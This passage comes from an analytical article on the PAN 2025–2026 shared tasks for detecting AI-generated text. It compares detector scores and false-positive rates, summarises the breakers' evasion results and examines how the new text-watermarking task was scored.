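| Seeliger (4th) | 0.925 | 8.2% | 10.3% |
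| Best baseline | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Huang (21st) | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

Liu's and Seeliger's detectors are almost level in the ranking, but Seeliger's flagged 16 times as many human texts. Huang's detector finished above Binoculars even though it flagged every human text. Huang's detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.864, so its main fault was its threshold. Its F1 was still 0.906 because machine texts outnumber human ones in much of the test set.

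PAN could fix this without rerunning anything. Every detector gives each text a score, and the test set has nearly 1,600 human texts, which is enough to set a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate.

### The 2026 contest

Galat and Rizoiu, whose team won the breakers' side in 2026, give the official top ten. These are seven of the entries, with lower scores better for the breaker:

| Entry | Place | Score |
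|---|---|---|
| uts-claude-v11 | 1st | 0.144 |
| uts-claude-v4 | 2nd | 0.164 |
| roundtrip_imper | 3rd | 0.197 |
| Dargk | 6th | 0.320 |
| Dargk, LoRA beta0 | 7th | 0.338 |
| source_anchored_synth | 9th | 0.499 |
| Anlam-Turing, direct | 10th | 0.926 |

It is unclear how the organisers calculated the score. If it is the detectors' average accuracy, the winning texts fooled them about 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the best attack in 2025. The test had only 20 topics, so the gaps between entries ranked next to each other mean little.

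The winning entry changed the style and narrative form of the texts and required no access to the contest's detectors. In preparation, Galat and Rizoiu generated 300 candidate texts with its main method and scored them with a panel of eight detectors and language-model judges.

Their other practice results predicted the contest rankings poorly. The 2025 winner's method got 57% to 99% of texts past one standard detector, depending on the generator, but at most 2.5% past a detector they had retrained on similar texts. An entry whose name suggests it used that method still came third. Another of their attacks fooled the retrained detectors about 80% of the time, but the entry that appears to use it came ninth.

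Galat and Rizoiu's own experiments suggest why. Most attacks that beat the detectors they had retrained failed against detectors trained only on PAN's public data, and vice versa. The contest's detectors were apparently more like those trained only on the public data. Evasion rates like 80% or 98.5% against a detector the attacker built are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work against anyone else's detector.

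*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that its detector placed seventh with a mean score of 0.887. The same detector scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set and had an AUROC of 0.891 on the 2026 one. Because the detector was the same, the drop must come from the texts. The 2026 texts may be harder in general or just less like the detector's training data, which could be closer to the 2025 test because PAN reuses some news articles from year to year. The 2026 figure is also the best of 11 versions that Condrey submitted, so it probably overstates the detector's performance a little.

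### Watermarks under unknown rewriting

PAN added a watermarking contest in 2026. A language model's watermark is normally added while the model is writing the text, but entrants had to mark existing political speeches, so the same method could also authenticate human writing.

According to PAN's *Text Watermarking*, entrants submit one program that inserts a watermark and another that looks for it. The organisers run the first program on hidden texts, alter the marked texts with varying severity, and run the second on the results. Entrants don't know the alterations in advance. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) states that the software can't carry information from one step to the next. Otherwise, it could save a list of the texts it had marked and look them up later.

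The score rewards both detection and fidelity to the original text:

$$\text{score}=\max(\text{BLEU},\ \text{BERTScore})\times\text{balanced accuracy}$$

BLEU measures how much of the original wording remains, and BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how much of the meaning remains. These are four of the results:

| System | Balanced accuracy | BLEU | BERTScore | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
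| yeyang (1st) | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.992 | 0.818 |
| aimoment (2nd) | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.988 | 0.775 |
| alex-csed-3n (6th) | 0.819 | 0.071 | 0.887 | 0.727 |
| Baseline | 0.720 | 0.014 | 0.880 | 0.633 |

The winning system had the best detection and kept nearly all of the original wording. BLEU did not affect any system's score because BERTScore was always higher. The sixth-placed system replaced almost all of the original wording and lost only 11% of its score for it. That penalty would be far too small for anyone who wanted to mark a speech without rewriting it.

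A program that left every text unchanged and guessed at random would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the scale effectively starts there, and the baseline is only 0.13 higher. The winner's balanced accuracy of 0.824 doesn't determine its false-positive rate, which could be anywhere from 0% to 35%, depending on how many marked texts the program missed.

The organisers choose the alterations and apply them automatically, so nobody competes to remove the watermarks. This makes the task closer to a fixed suite with a hidden attack list than to the Voight-Kampff contest. Hiding the list keeps entrants from training on its exact alterations, which the winners of the RAID competition could do, but the task doesn't test a watermark against someone trying to remove it.

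### Cost and repeatability

A developer can run a detector on RAID and upload the scores at any time. The 2026 contest ran from January, when PAN released the training data, to the conference in September. The organisers had to recruit breakers, prepare the summaries and run everyone's software. The contest produced one set of results, in which the breakers' side covered 20 topics.

The ban on internet access makes the detectors easy to rerun, but it excludes commercial products that work only on their makers' servers. A school can't use the contest to choose between these products unless the companies package them for PAN.

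The attacks are harder to reproduce than the detectors. Anyone with the breakers' texts can reuse them, but producing new ones on other topics requires the model that wrote the originals. Galat and Rizoiu point out that exact reproduction of their work will become impossible when the companies withdraw the models they used.

A contest's texts also become a fixed attack set once builders can train on them. The organisers could separate the effect of this training from real progress by running each year's winning detector, unchanged, on the next year's texts. Condrey's two scores are an example of such a comparison. Because the software is already stored, the comparison would mainly require computing time.
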